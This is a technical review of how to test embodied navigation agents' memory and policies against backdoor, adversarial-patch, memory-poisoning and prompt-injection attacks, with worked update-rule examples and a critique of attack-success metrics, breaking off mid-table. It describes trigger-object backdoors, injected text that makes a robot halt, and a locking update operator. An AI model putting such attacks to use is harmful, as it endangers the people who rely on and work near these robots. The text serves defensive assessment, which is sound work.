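# Testing and protecting the memory and policy of embodied navigation agents against backdoor and adversarial attacks

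## How a navigation agent sees, remembers and chooses its next move

An embodied navigation agent is a physical or simulated robot that moves towards a goal by repeatedly sensing, remembering and acting. The goal might be a point in a building, a kind of object, or the end of a route that a person has described in ordinary language. Engineers have worked on camera-guided navigation since the 1980s, and for most of that time their robots made a metric map, located themselves on it and planned a path. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, point out that this geometric approach suits open-ended requests less well, because a phrase such as "the chair beside the window" doesn't give the robot coordinates. Many recent agents therefore include a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images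 and text and returns text, scores or features linking the two.

The newer designs also give an attacker more ways to interfere. An attacker can plant false entries in the agent's memory, hide harmful behavior in the policy that chooses its actions, or place an object in view that misleads an agent that hasn't been tampered with. To test for any of these attacks, an assessor has to know how the agent turns camera images into movement.

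The process is a loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$. A rule called the state update writes that observation into the state $m_t$, which is everything the agent carries from one step to the next, such as maps, text history and its estimated position. The policy $\pi$ then turns the observation, the state and the goal $g$ into an action:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, g)$$

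In robotics papers, "state" can also mean the robot's true position and heading, which the agent can only estimate. The action moves the robot, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent issues a stop command.

### One search for a chair

A robot in the hall of a flat it has never entered is asked to find a chair. A bathroom and a kitchen open off the hall, and the only chair is in a study at the far end. *VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this kind of search that is easy to follow because it has a separate part for each job.

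The robot has a camera that returns a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. An odometry sensor measures how far the robot has moved and turned since the start. The robot begins with a full turn on the spot. The software converts each depth image into points in space, discards those too low or too high to block the robot, and marks the rest as obstacles on a grid viewed from above. Each boundary between explored and unexplored floor is a frontier, and the midpoint of each frontier becomes a place the robot could go next. In the hall, this gives one candidate at each of the three doors.

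Geometry gives no hint about which door leads to a chair. For that, a VLM called BLIP-2 compares the colour image with a short sentence about a chair lying ahead, and returns a similarity score. The system writes the score onto a second grid, the value map, over all the floor that the camera covers and no obstacle hides. Each score carries a confidence $c$, which is 1 along the centre line of the view and falls to 0 at its left and right edges. If a new view overlaps an old one, the update takes a weighted average:

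$$v^{new} = \frac{c^{curr}v^{curr} + c^{prev}v^{prev}}{c^{curr} + c^{prev}}$$

Suppose the floor by the study door first scores 0.2 when the robot faces it squarely (confidence 1), and later scores 0.6 when it is halfway towards the edge of the view (confidence 0.5). The stored value becomes (0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.33, which is closer to the first score because that score had higher confidence. The rule does not check whether either score was right.

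The robot heads for the frontier with the highest value. A lower-level component, which Yokoyama and colleagues trained in simulation for 2.5 billion steps, drives it there. This component takes the depth image and the distance and heading to the chosen point, and outputs a step of 0.25 m or a turn of 30 degrees. Other systems use a classical path planner instead. Because the component receives no colour image, a printed poster cannot affect it directly, though the poster can still change which door the robot drives towards.

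Meanwhile, an object detector runs on the incoming images. Once it detects a chair, the nearest point on that chair replaces the frontier as the destination, and the robot issues STOP when it is close enough. A single false detection can therefore cut short a search that was going well. If the robot runs out of frontiers before a chair is detected, it also stops, and the search has failed. The agent has to decide for itself when to stop because of a convention recommended in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), since a robot that merely passes the goal has not shown that it recognised it.

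*MarvisNav* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memory helps a navigation agent. The agent draws the available routes on the camera image, labels each with a letter, and colours it according to whether unexplored space remains nearby. A VLM then picks a letter. With coloured routes, the agent succeeded in 81.2% of searches in HM3D, a collection of scanned interiors. With the VLM and the rest of the system unchanged, success fell to 71.9% without memory cues on the routes, and to 73.6% when a written summary of the ten most recent visits replaced the colours. Memory therefore affects the choice of route, but how much depends heavily on how the agent presents it to the VLM. If corrupting a text log has little effect, corrupting the agent's map may still have a larger one.

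### Two tasks and several ways to build the agent

The chair search is an example of zero-shot object navigation (ZSON), which means finding a named kind of object in an unfamiliar place without training for that task. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent follows a route described in ordinary language. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of this task. In the same flat, a VLN request might be "go down the hall past the bathroom, enter the study and stop by the desk". The ZSON agent has to guess where chairs are likely to be and keep track of where it has looked, while the VLN agent has to match each phrase to what the camera shows and track how far through the instruction it is.

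Developers train a navigation policy by showing a network many demonstrated routes, or by rewarding it for reaching goals, until it maps observations to actions. A zero-shot system instead combines ready-made models that were not trained for this particular task. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides zero-shot systems into fixed workflows, where the designer decides when to query the model, and agents, where the model decides when to look, move or stop. As an agent of the second kind, with only a colour camera, four basic actions and no map, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 83% of 100 VLN episodes, compared with 62% in each of two fixed workflows. The best trained policy in the comparison had a published score of 77.4%, though on the full validation set rather than the same 100 episodes.

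The label "zero-shot" is slightly misleading for a security assessor. The VLFM system needed no training in object search, but it relies on BLIP-2, object detectors and a driving policy, all of which were trained. Any of them could contain a hidden fault. In a single trained policy, the same risk is limited to one set of weights and its training data.

### Where the tests take place

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, because training real robots is slow, can injure people or damage the robot, and is hard to repeat under identical conditions (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019, *Habitat*). The Habitat simulator renders thousands of camera frames per second and lets a virtual robot move freely through a scanned building, including into its walls. The buildings often come from *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), a dataset built from 194,400 colour-and-depth images of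 90 building-scale scenes.

Room-to-Room (R2R) adds written instructions. Anderson and colleagues collected 21,567 of them, averaging 29 words, for 7,189 paths through the Matterport3D buildings. In the original version, the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints about 2.25 m apart. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) moved the routes into Habitat, where the agent moves in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 15 degrees. Zhou and colleagues used this version, called R2R-CE for "continuous environments".

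Scores in these settings do not carry over reliably to a real flat. In the VLN survey by Wang and colleagues, a single-network agent that used only colour images succeeded in 61% of simulated episodes and 22% of real ones. A system that separated planning from driving succeeded 51% of the time on the real robot. There is no reason to assume that the effect of an attack carries over any better.

### Scoring a run

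Two measures appear in almost every study. Success rate (SR) is the share of tasks completed. SPL, or success weighted by path length, also takes account of how direct the route was. For $N$ episodes, let $S_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $d_i$ be the length of the shortest path to the goal and $r_i$ the distance the robot actually travelled. The directness $e_i$ is then 1 for the shortest possible route and falls as the robot wanders:

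$$e_i = \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i, r_i)}, \qquad SR = \frac{S_1 + \dots + S_N}{N}, \qquad SPL = \frac{S_1 e_1 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}$$

Say the robot looks for the chair four times, and the shortest path is 6 m each time. It succeeds three times, after travelling 6 m, 8 m and 12 m, and fails once. SR is 3/4, or 75%. SPL is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 56%. An attack that only sends the robot on detours would lower SPL but not SR.

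The definition of success varies. R2R accepts a stop less than 3 m from the goal. For object search, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) suggests a stop within 1 m of the object's surface, at a spot from which the robot could see it. The paper also lists weaknesses of SPL, two of which matter for security work. First, all failures score zero, so a robot that halts just short of the chair gets the same score as one that never left the hall or one that an attacker led to the front door. Second, turning on the spot adds nothing to path length, so SPL may not reveal an attack that leaves the robot spinning for a while before it finds the chair. Attack studies therefore add an attack success rate (ASR), which they define in different ways.

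Navigation agents also fail without an attack, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with navigation. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 63 failed object searches by Claude Opus 5.5, with a model's help and no independent human check. In 39 of them, they judged that the target was visible but the robot had stopped outside the approved viewpoints or beside an unlabelled object. Any measurement of an attack's effect therefore needs a baseline from the same episodes without the attack.

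### Four kinds of attack

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) divides attacks into physical ones, which alter the surroundings, and model-based ones, which target the model itself. This division helps testers find the weak component. Classifying attacks by what the attacker changes and how long the change lasts is more useful, because testers also need to know how long to keep watching.

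| Attack | What the attacker changes | How long the change lasts | In the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | An input or object, designed to make an unmodified model err | While the altered input or object reaches the sensors | A patterned poster by the bathroom door raises that door's chair score |
| Backdoor | The policy or another trained part, usually during training | As long as those weights stay in use, though the behaviour lies dormant until a chosen trigger appears | The robot finds chairs normally until a certain vase stands in the hall, then drives to the front door |
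| Memory poisoning | The stored state | Until something overwrites or deletes the entry | A false entry marks the study as searched, so the robot skips it |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's inputs, which the model treats as an instruction | While the text stays in the model's input, or longer if the agent stores it | A note on the fridge orders robots to halt, and the robot halts |

Wang, Hu and Mu write the adversarial case as a small addition to the observation, $V' = V + \delta$, that changes the command the agent chooses. An attacker can introduce this addition in either of the two ways that *AdvNav* (2026) distinguishes, by altering the scene (an object's texture or shape, or an added patch) or by altering the agent's image stream directly. The poster is an attack of the first kind, and a visitor could hang it. The second kind requires some access to the robot's camera feed or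 software.

*Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes memory poisoning by its persistence, describing it as corruption of the agent's experience store that causes lasting unsafe behaviour. In practice, other attacks can turn into memory poisoning. If the agent copies the fridge note into its text history, the prompt injection becomes a poisoned memory. Similarly, the poster's inflated score may stay on the value map after somebody takes the poster down.

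### Why a small error grows

Each action a moving agent takes determines what its camera records next, so one mistake can affect the images that follow, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph can start afresh on the next. If the poster leads the robot into the bathroom, the robot is still in the wrong room once the poster is out of sight. Its next images show tiles and a sink, it adds the bathroom to its map, and it is now further from the study.

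Imperfect motion makes this worse. In Habitat, a robot that commands a 0.25 m step may slide along a wall and end up somewhere else. In trials on a four-legged robot, Zhou and colleagues found that their software reported the movement the agent had requested rather than the actual movement, so the agent could follow a wrong heading after an incomplete turn.

Training can leave an agent poorly prepared for such situations. A policy that learns only from correct routes has little experience of being off them. *DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (2025) and *DA-Nav* (2026) both describe how small deviations then accumulate until the robot is in places unlike anything in its training data. The R2R paper had already tested one remedy, letting the agent follow its own choices during training, including its mistakes. The success rate rose from 27.1% to 38.6% in buildings the agent had trained in, but only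 from 19.6% to 21.8% in new ones.

Some agents can recover from an early disturbance. In examples from *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), one agent continued along the wrong path after a disturbance, while another, trained by comparing groups of attempted routes, backtracked and reached the goal. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often agents recover.

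A test should therefore continue after the attack has ended. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), a study of policies that map images and instructions directly to robot actions, notes that most evaluations either keep the disturbance in place for the whole episode or measure the error only during the attack. The study instead removes the disturbance and continues to follow the robot. It also includes comparison runs in which the camera is blocked or the robot makes non-adversarial action errors of matching size or persistent direction. Without those runs, a tester could not tell whether the robot failed to recover because of the attack itself or because it had been pushed off course for that long.

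## Listing what the agent stores and what can write to it

Whether a robot recovers from a disturbance depends partly on what it stored during the disturbance, so an assessor needs a list of the agent's full state before choosing an attack. The list has to include more than what the designers call memory. The target the robot has committed to, the number of instructions it has completed and the places where an earlier attempt failed all outlast the images that produced them and affect later actions.

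For each store, the assessor records:

- what the agent writes there, such as a score, a feature vector, a sentence or a position
- which component writes it, and which inputs that component depends on
- how a new entry combines with an old one
- how long an entry lasts
- which components read it, and what they use it to decide
- what would correct an error, and whether the robot must look at the place again for that to happen

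The state-update code shows what the agent stores and what writes to it, which system diagrams often leave out. One practical method is to save the full state at two consecutive steps and compare the copies, then do the same before and after a reset. Anything that remains after the reset can carry an error into the next task. An attacker usually influences an entry indirectly, through the component that writes it. In the chair search, BLIP-2 writes the scores, but anyone who can hang a poster in the hall can influence them.

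The contents of one store can also affect what is written to another. In *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (2025), the VLM's prompt includes the agent's recent actions. The VLM scores four directions of movement, and the system projects those scores onto a value map. An error in the action history can therefore cause an error on the map, and clearing the history does not remove it from the map.

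### Value maps and semantic maps

VLFM updates the scores on its value map by the weighted average given earlier. The confidence stored with each score has its own rule:

$$c^{new} = \frac{(c^{curr})^2 + (c^{prev})^2}{c^{curr} + c^{prev}}$$

The result lies between the old and new confidences, closer to the higher one. It does not record how often the robot has looked, so a patch seen once at full confidence has the same confidence, 1, as a patch seen fifty times at full confidence. *Think, Remember, Navigate* (2025) uses a similar average but also lowers the confidence with distance, so distant views count for less.

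The value map lasts for one search, because its scores concern one target. Yokoyama and colleagues also tested simpler rules for updating it. On HM3D, the agent succeeded in 44.5% of searches when each new score overwrote the old one, 51.8% when the system averaged the two equally, and 52.5% with confidence weighting. Overwriting removes a false score fastest, but it lowered success in ordinary searches by eight percentage points compared with confidence weighting, so designers have a good reason, unrelated to security, to keep part of the old value.

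A semantic map records what is where. Huang, Mees and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation*, describe VLMaps, a grid viewed from above. An image encoder turns each pixel into a feature vector, a list of numbers that can be compared with words. The software projects the pixels onto the grid and stores the plain average of the $n$ vectors $q_i$ that land in each cell:

$$M(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

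To find a sofa, the system compares each cell with a list of words and labels the cell with the best match. *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025), an extended version, keeps the same average.

Because the average is over pixels, a close view can outweigh several distant ones. If a misleading close-up puts 400 pixels into a cell and each later view adds 100, it takes four accurate views to reduce the misleading pixels to half the total. The map may never receive those views, since Huang and colleagues build it first and navigate with it afterwards. An error then lasts until somebody rebuilds the map. It can also affect several robots, because different robots can derive their own obstacle maps from a shared copy.

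### Topological and scene graphs

The coloured routes in MarvisNav come from a topological graph, which stores places as nodes and the routes between them as edges. The software keeps a grid of free, occupied and unknown cells, reduces the free space to a skeleton of paths, and updates the graph as the grid changes. The end of a path counts as unexplored while a frontier remains beside it, and a junction counts as open while at least one directly connected node has a frontier. Correcting a node's colour therefore achieves little if the error is in the grid, because the next update will restore the wrong colour.

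Scene graphs store objects, and the rules for merging and deleting those objects vary widely. *MessyMem* (2026), a memory system for mobile robots that handle objects, merges nearby detections that have the same label and keeps a running average of their position. If a detector mislabels a chair, the system creates a separate node under the false label, and later correct detections of the chair will not merge with it.

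Deleting an object from memory can be harder than adding one. *T-ConSG* (2026), a laser-based scene graph for changing environments such as construction sites, only adds to its static map during normal observation and needs an explicit removal event to delete anything. *LOST-3DSG* (2026) switches removal off while the robot explores, to avoid discarding valid objects too early, then removes missing objects or marks them as uncertain once exploration ends. A false node added during exploration therefore stays at least until exploration ends, so the inventory should record each deletion rule and the phase in which it applies.

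*ConsistNav* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of candidate objects instead of a full graph. A sighting that fits the target raises a candidate's confidence by $\alpha$, while a contrary sighting lowers it by only $0.12\alpha$. Unless the confidence is near its upper limit, it takes nine contrary sightings to undo one false one. But ConsistNav also counts sightings and pursues a candidate only while supporting sightings outnumber contrary ones, so a single contrary sighting can disqualify a candidate that rests on one false sighting. An inventory that listed only the confidence would greatly overstate how slowly the agent corrects itself.

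### Text and images in the prompt

A VLM has no record of earlier steps unless the system puts one in its prompt. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLN agent the last eight observations in detail. Every eight new observations form a chunk, which one model summarises in text. Once five summaries accumulate, the system compresses them into a long-term block and appends it to the earlier blocks. A second model reads the whole history to decide where to go.

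A false observation thus leaves the recent window after eight more steps, but its description can last for the rest of the task, and the second model can no longer check the summary against the original image. Two frames from each chunk also carry over into the next, so one misleading image can affect two summaries. The agent depends on this history. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the average path grew from 16.9 m to 39.1 m.

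The same agent keeps two smaller stores that an assessor could easily miss. One is the current target, which the system holds until the robot reaches or passes it, stops making progress, or exceeds the budget for getting there. The other is a counter that records which part of the instruction the agent is following:

$$k_t = \min(k_{t-1} + c_{t-1}, N)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parts, and $c$ is 1 when the model marks the current part as complete and 0 otherwise. The counter never goes down, so if the model wrongly marks the bathroom as passed, the agent moves on to the next part and cannot return to the earlier part under this rule.

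### Recurrent hidden state

A recurrent policy keeps its memory as an array of numbers that the network itself reads and updates. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *StateLinFormer*, use this rule:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)v_t^\top$$

The network computes the vectors $k_t$ and $v_t$ from the current observation and the previous action, and $\phi$ is a feature mapping. To choose an action, the network multiplies $M_t$ by another vector, $\phi(q_t)$, so past observations have the most influence when their $k$ resembles the current $q$.

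The rule only adds observations and has no term that removes a false one or makes it fade, though later observations may outweigh or cancel it. An engineer cannot delete the false observation on its own because it is not stored as a separate entry, and a reset would also erase everything useful.

How often resets happen therefore matters. Chen and colleagues compared their policy with a Transformer policy that had a 100-step window, which they cleared after every task. Their own policy kept its state through a sequence of tasks in the same building so that the robot could get used to its surroundings. This also lets a false observation from one task influence the next.

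### Memory kept between tasks

Other agents keep readable records between tasks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VTM-Nav*, describe an object-search agent that starts each task at a new position but retains what it has recorded about the building. At every step, a VLM returns a room label, a list of visible objects and a short description. A new room enters the memory after repeated support or one high-confidence observation. For an object seen in the room, the confidence $\gamma_o$ changes as follows:

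$$\gamma_o \leftarrow \min(1, \gamma_o + \Delta)$$

A successful search adds a larger $\Delta$ than a sighting. The update equations include no decrease for a visit that finds nothing. When a later task has the same target object, the system puts the stored record in the VLM's prompt and can use it to re-rank the routes visible from the robot's current position. A false record could raise the rank of the wrong door, but re-ranking cannot add a route that is missing from the current observation.

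*HTCE* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) extends the memory across buildings. Many copies of the agent run in parallel, each loading a shared snapshot at the start of a task and writing an updated one at the end, so one copy's error can reach others. When HTCE ranks places to search, each additional sighting of the target adds 0.03 to a place's score, while a recorded success adds 0.20, so one false success outweighs six correct sightings. In the experiments, the benchmark's evaluator supplied the success result for each search. A robot in a real flat has no such evaluator, so the assessor has to find out what writes the success record there.

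Keeping the memory between tasks may bring only a modest benefit. When Xu and colleagues cleared VTM-Nav's memory after each task, its success rate on the first version of HM3D fell from 59.6% to 59.4% and its SPL from 31.8% to 30.5%.

### One false reading under five update rules

For example, a map cell that should hold the value 0.2 might receive a false first reading of 0.9, followed only by correct readings of 0.2. The false reading has full confidence, as if the robot had directly faced the cell.

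| Update rule | After the false reading | After 1 honest reading | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Running average | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| VLFM, honest readings at confidence 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| VLFM, honest readings at confidence 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Keeping the maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Locked after the first reading | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

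A running average gives every reading equal weight, so after $n$ honest readings the cell holds $0.2 + 0.7/(n+1)$. Under VLFM's rule, confidence does not accumulate. When every reading has confidence 1, the stored confidence stays at 1, and the first honest reading changes the cell's value to (1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.55. Each further honest reading halves the remaining error, so after $n$ of them the cell holds $0.2 + 0.7/2^n$.

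A reading also changes the stored value less when the cell is far from the centre of the view. A cell two thirds of the way from the centre to the edge gets a confidence of 0.25. If the robot only sees the cell at that angle, the first clean reading lowers the stored value from 0.9 to (0.25 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) / 1.25 = 0.76. The stored confidence falls from 1 to 0.85, so the next reading has slightly more influence.

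The comparison depends on when the false reading arrives. If the cell has already received ten honest readings at full confidence, the false 0.9 raises a running average only to about 0.26, but it raises VLFM's value to 0.55, the same value as after a single honest reading. The property that lets VLFM discard an old error quickly also gives a new error more influence. A tester who injects a false reading only at the start of an episode would miss this effect.

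Keeping the maximum and locking the entry look identical in the table, but they respond differently to other errors. If the false reading is too low, the maximum rule corrects it at the next genuine reading, while a lock preserves it. If the system locked the cell while it held 0.2, the lock would protect it from the false 0.9. In the scene graph of *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), an object-detection system, a locked node continues to represent its object whatever the scores of competing nodes. VTM-Nav's confidence and the instruction counter of Peng and colleagues are closer to the maximum rule, since neither decreases under its update equation.

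### When the robot does not look again

The calculation assumes that honest readings arrive. In practice, the robot's route determines whether they do, and the route depends on the stored value.

In VLFM, the robot heads towards places with high scores, so a false 0.9 may lead it, after a detour, to the observations that correct the score. Suppose instead that the number is the estimated chance that a passage is blocked, and that the planner avoids any cell above 0.5. Under a running average, two genuine readings would lower the value to 0.43 and reopen the passage, but the planner sends the robot another way. If the passage can't be seen from the new route, the average receives no new readings, so $n$ stays at 0 and the cell stays at 0.9 for as long as the map lasts.

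A false low score in a value map can delay the robot's visit to a room. If the study door should score 0.6 but holds a false 0.1, and the bathroom and kitchen doors each score 0.3, the robot tries the bathroom and kitchen first. VLFM does not discard a frontier because its score is low, so the robot can still reach the study later if it has steps left. The published tests allowed 500 steps.

Other designs discourage a return more strongly. ConsistNav excludes candidates marked as failed and penalizes goals in regions where an earlier pursuit failed. In MarvisNav, a wrong "explored" label could deter the agent just as strongly. Wang and colleagues asked the VLM Qwen3.5-Plus to score several routes in one fixed scene from 0 to 10. When a written history recorded a route as explored, the model still gave it an average of 2.30, compared with 1.67 for an unvisited route. When the exploration state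 was marked directly on the routes, the explored route scored 0. The test is small, but it suggests that a format that helps the VLM use correct memory can also make it follow false memory more closely.

Some designs make entries easier to check. In *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (2026), the robot stores the camera position from which it saw each object. It can then check an entry, though it has to travel back to a similar viewpoint to do so.

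A test should therefore log how often the robot observes the affected place after the false entry, along with the stored value. If the value hasn't changed after twenty untampered observations, the update rule is at fault. If the robot hasn't observed the place, the tester should look at how it chooses its route.

### What attacks have demonstrated

The figures for the 0.2 cell follow from the update rules alone and describe only what happens to a false entry once it exists. Only experiments can show whether an attacker can create such an entry and whether it would change the robot's route.

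In *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that false entries can enter through the camera. They altered objects so that a VLM mislabelled them, which distorted the semantic map and degraded navigation in VLMaps and three other agents. How long a false entry remains after the object is gone is a separate question.

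*VIRUS* (ICML 2026) describes a persistent backdoor attack on the state update of ZSON agents and reports very high success rates. The attack uses its own irreversible update operator to lock the corruption into memory. The results show what an attacker can do with such an operator, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent's ordinary averaging rule would preserve a false reading. An assessor should test the original rule separately and find out what access an attacker would need to change it.

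The completed inventory for the six designs describes their original rules, with no attacker interfering.

| Design | What is written, and by what | How entries combine | How long they last | What reads them | What would correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value map (VLFM) | Target scores, from BLIP-2 | Confidence-weighted average | One search | Frontier selection | New views of the same floor, ideally near the centre of the image |
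| Semantic map (VLMaps) | Feature vectors, from an image encoder | Plain average over pixels | Until somebody rebuilds the map | Landmark search and obstacle maps, possibly on several robots | More honest views during mapping, or a rebuild afterwards |
| Topological and scene graphs (MarvisNav, *MessyMem*, *LOST-3DSG*) | Places from depth images, or objects from a detector | Updates from a grid, or merging by label and position | One search in MarvisNav; until removal in LOST-3DSG | Route choice or object lookup | New depth readings, or a view of the place while removal is on |
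| Prompt history (Peng and colleagues) | Images and text summaries, from the camera and a summarising model | Appending, then compression | Eight observations for recent images; the whole task for summaries | The model that chooses the next target | Later contrary entries, though the false summary stays |
| Recurrent hidden state (StateLinFormer) | An array of numbers, from the policy network | Addition | Until a reset | The policy network | Later observations that outweigh it, or a reset |
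| Memory between tasks (VTM-Nav, HTCE) | Rooms, objects and successful routes, from a VLM and the task outcome | Matching records merge; VTM-Nav's confidence only rises | Across tasks in one building (VTM-Nav) or several (HTCE) | The VLM's prompt and the ranking of places or routes | A competing record with more support, or deletion |

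## Choosing the attacker and deciding what counts as a successful attack

The inventory shows which inputs can change each store. Who can reach those inputs depends on where the robot works and who supplied its parts. A hospital visitor can leave a poster in a corridor but can't edit the robot's map software, while a company that supplies model weights may never enter the hospital. An assessor should choose a realistic attacker before choosing an attack, and then decide which outcomes that attacker would count as success.

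### What the attacker can reach

| Access | What it makes possible | Deployments it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Placing objects or text in the building | Misleading views, written notes that a model obeys, or a trigger for an existing backdoor | Shops, hospitals, hotels, and homes with visitors |
| Controlling instructions | Hostile text inside the request itself | Robots that take requests from the public or from another company's software |
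| Altering sensor data | Changes to any image or motion reading, for as long as the access lasts | Robots that send images over a network for processing |
| Contributing training data | A backdoor, or generally worse navigation | Policies that learn from public datasets or from many customers' robots |
| Supplying model weights | A backdoor planted with full control over training | Agents that developers assemble from downloaded models |
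| Changing the agent's software | Almost anything, including a new state-update rule | Robots that depend on outside libraries, remote updates or contract maintenance |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists similar capabilities for machine learning in general. It groups a poster and an edited camera frame together as control of the model's inputs. But a robot soon drives past a poster, while an attacker who controls the image stream can alter every frame of the journey. An attacker can sometimes interfere with the images without breaking into the software. The navigation-safety survey by Wang and colleagues includes attacks that disturb the camera with lasers or electromagnetic signals.

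A backdoor attacker usually needs access twice, once during training and again while the robot is at work. In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, He, Chen and colleagues describe an attack called IPR in which the attacker controls the training data and process, then uploads the finished model for others to download. The triggers are a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door. The attacker can bring such an object into the house, or train the backdoor on a photograph of one already there. In the second case nobody has to enter the building, so checking what visitors carry would not help.

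An attacker can also have much narrower access to training. Wang and colleagues describe federated learning, in which robots in many homes train one shared policy without sending their raw images to a central server. A malicious participant can manipulate the data in its own home to influence the policy that everyone receives.

An attacker who can change the software hardly needs a subtle attack, because they could send the robot to the front door directly. This case is still worth testing because a replaced update rule, like the irreversible operator in the VIRUS attack, might go unnoticed for longer than a robot that openly disobeys.

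### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture, training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything between the two grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and then uses it on the target, which requires no inside knowledge of the target. This can work because different models often learn similar decision boundaries.

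These labels describe what the attacker knows about the model, and an attack that requires little knowledge can still require a great deal of access. *AdvNav* is a black-box attack because it doesn't use the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. But its attacker edits every image the agent receives, reads the probability of each possible action, and sees navigation scores that depend on knowing where the goal is. The attacker can also run the same task up to 200 times, in 20 rounds of 10 candidates. A developer can do all this in a simulator, but someone trying to misdirect a real robot in a hospital corridor can't reset it and repeat the same run.

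Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PINA*, also call their attack black-box. It places text in the inputs of agents that plan with a large language model. They assume the attacker has a simulator that matches the target's overall architecture and its input and output formats, which is closer to grey-box knowledge. They tuned the text on an indoor agent running GPT-3.5 and tested it on that agent, then tested whether it transferred to the same design running GPT-4 and to an outdoor agent.

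A developer who has the weights should run white-box attacks even if no real attacker would have them. A failed black-box attack may only mean that the search was weak. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that passed weak tests before stronger attacks broke them. If a white-box attack succeeds, the developer can repeat it with the access a real attacker would have and see how much of the damage remains.

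### Why published success rates don't compare

Testers should fix the attacker's aim before the test begins. Suppose a robot is looking for a chair, and the attacker uses a vase in the hall to send it to the front door instead. A run that ends in the bathroom is a failed task but not a successful attack. If the attacker only wants to keep the robot from finding the chair, a run that ends in either place is a successful attack.

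AdvNav counts an attack as successful when the agent completes a task without the attack but fails it under attack. It reports the attack success rate (ASR) as a proportion of instructions, but doesn't say whether the denominator includes tasks the agent failed even without the attack. Its other results suggest that these tasks are excluded. One agent has an ASR of 87.3%, so if all tasks were included, it must have completed at least 87.3% of them without the attack. That is very unlikely, because its runs without the attack ended 5.35 m from the goal on average.

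He et al. calculate the attack success rate (ASR) by dividing the number of times the agent stops by the number of times it sees the trigger. During the test, software moves the agent along the correct route regardless of its own choices, so it always meets the trigger. This isolates the policy's reaction well but leaves out the chance that the robot never reaches the trigger. If the robot would pass a yoga ball used as the trigger in only 60% of tasks when steering itself, an ASR of 100% per sighting would affect at most 60% of tasks. In R2R, stopping within 3 m of the goal counts as completing the task, so stopping at a trigger in that area could count as both a successful attack and a successful task. Testers should also run an unmodified agent on the same routes to measure how often it would stop there anyway.

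For the indoor agent, Liu and colleagues define failure as a drop in SPL of five standard deviations, but do not say which standard deviation they mean. With GPT-3.5, this agent's clean SPL was 14.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Since SPL can't be negative, it can fall by five standard deviations only if one standard deviation is no more than 2.86 points (14.3/5). Scores on single tasks normally vary far more than that, because every failure scores 0 and a reasonably direct success scores well above 14.3. The threshold therefore probably applies to averages over several tasks or runs. For the outdoor agent, which always succeeded when not attacked, Liu and colleagues counted any deviation caused by the injected text as a complete failure, so the paper's indoor and outdoor ASRs measure different things.

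The number of attempts matters as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine attacks that try to make chatbots answer harmful requests. In one published comparison, a method with an ASR of 89% had 392 chances per request, while the method it appeared to beat, at 31%, had one scored response. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is:

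$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Similarly, if a navigation agent fails a certain task by chance in 1% of clean runs, the probability of at least one failure in 200 runs with a harmless change to the image is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%.

This may affect some of AdvNav's comparisons. A plain change in brightness, tuned with the same query budget, had an attack success rate of 7.67% against the trained policy HAMT and 48.6% against MapGPT, an agent built on a general-purpose model. MapGPT may be more sensitive to brightness, but its answers may also vary more from run to run. Only repeated clean runs with the same number of attempts would distinguish these explanations.

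### Two hundred tasks, with and without the attack

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks clean and then the same 200 under attack, once each.

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
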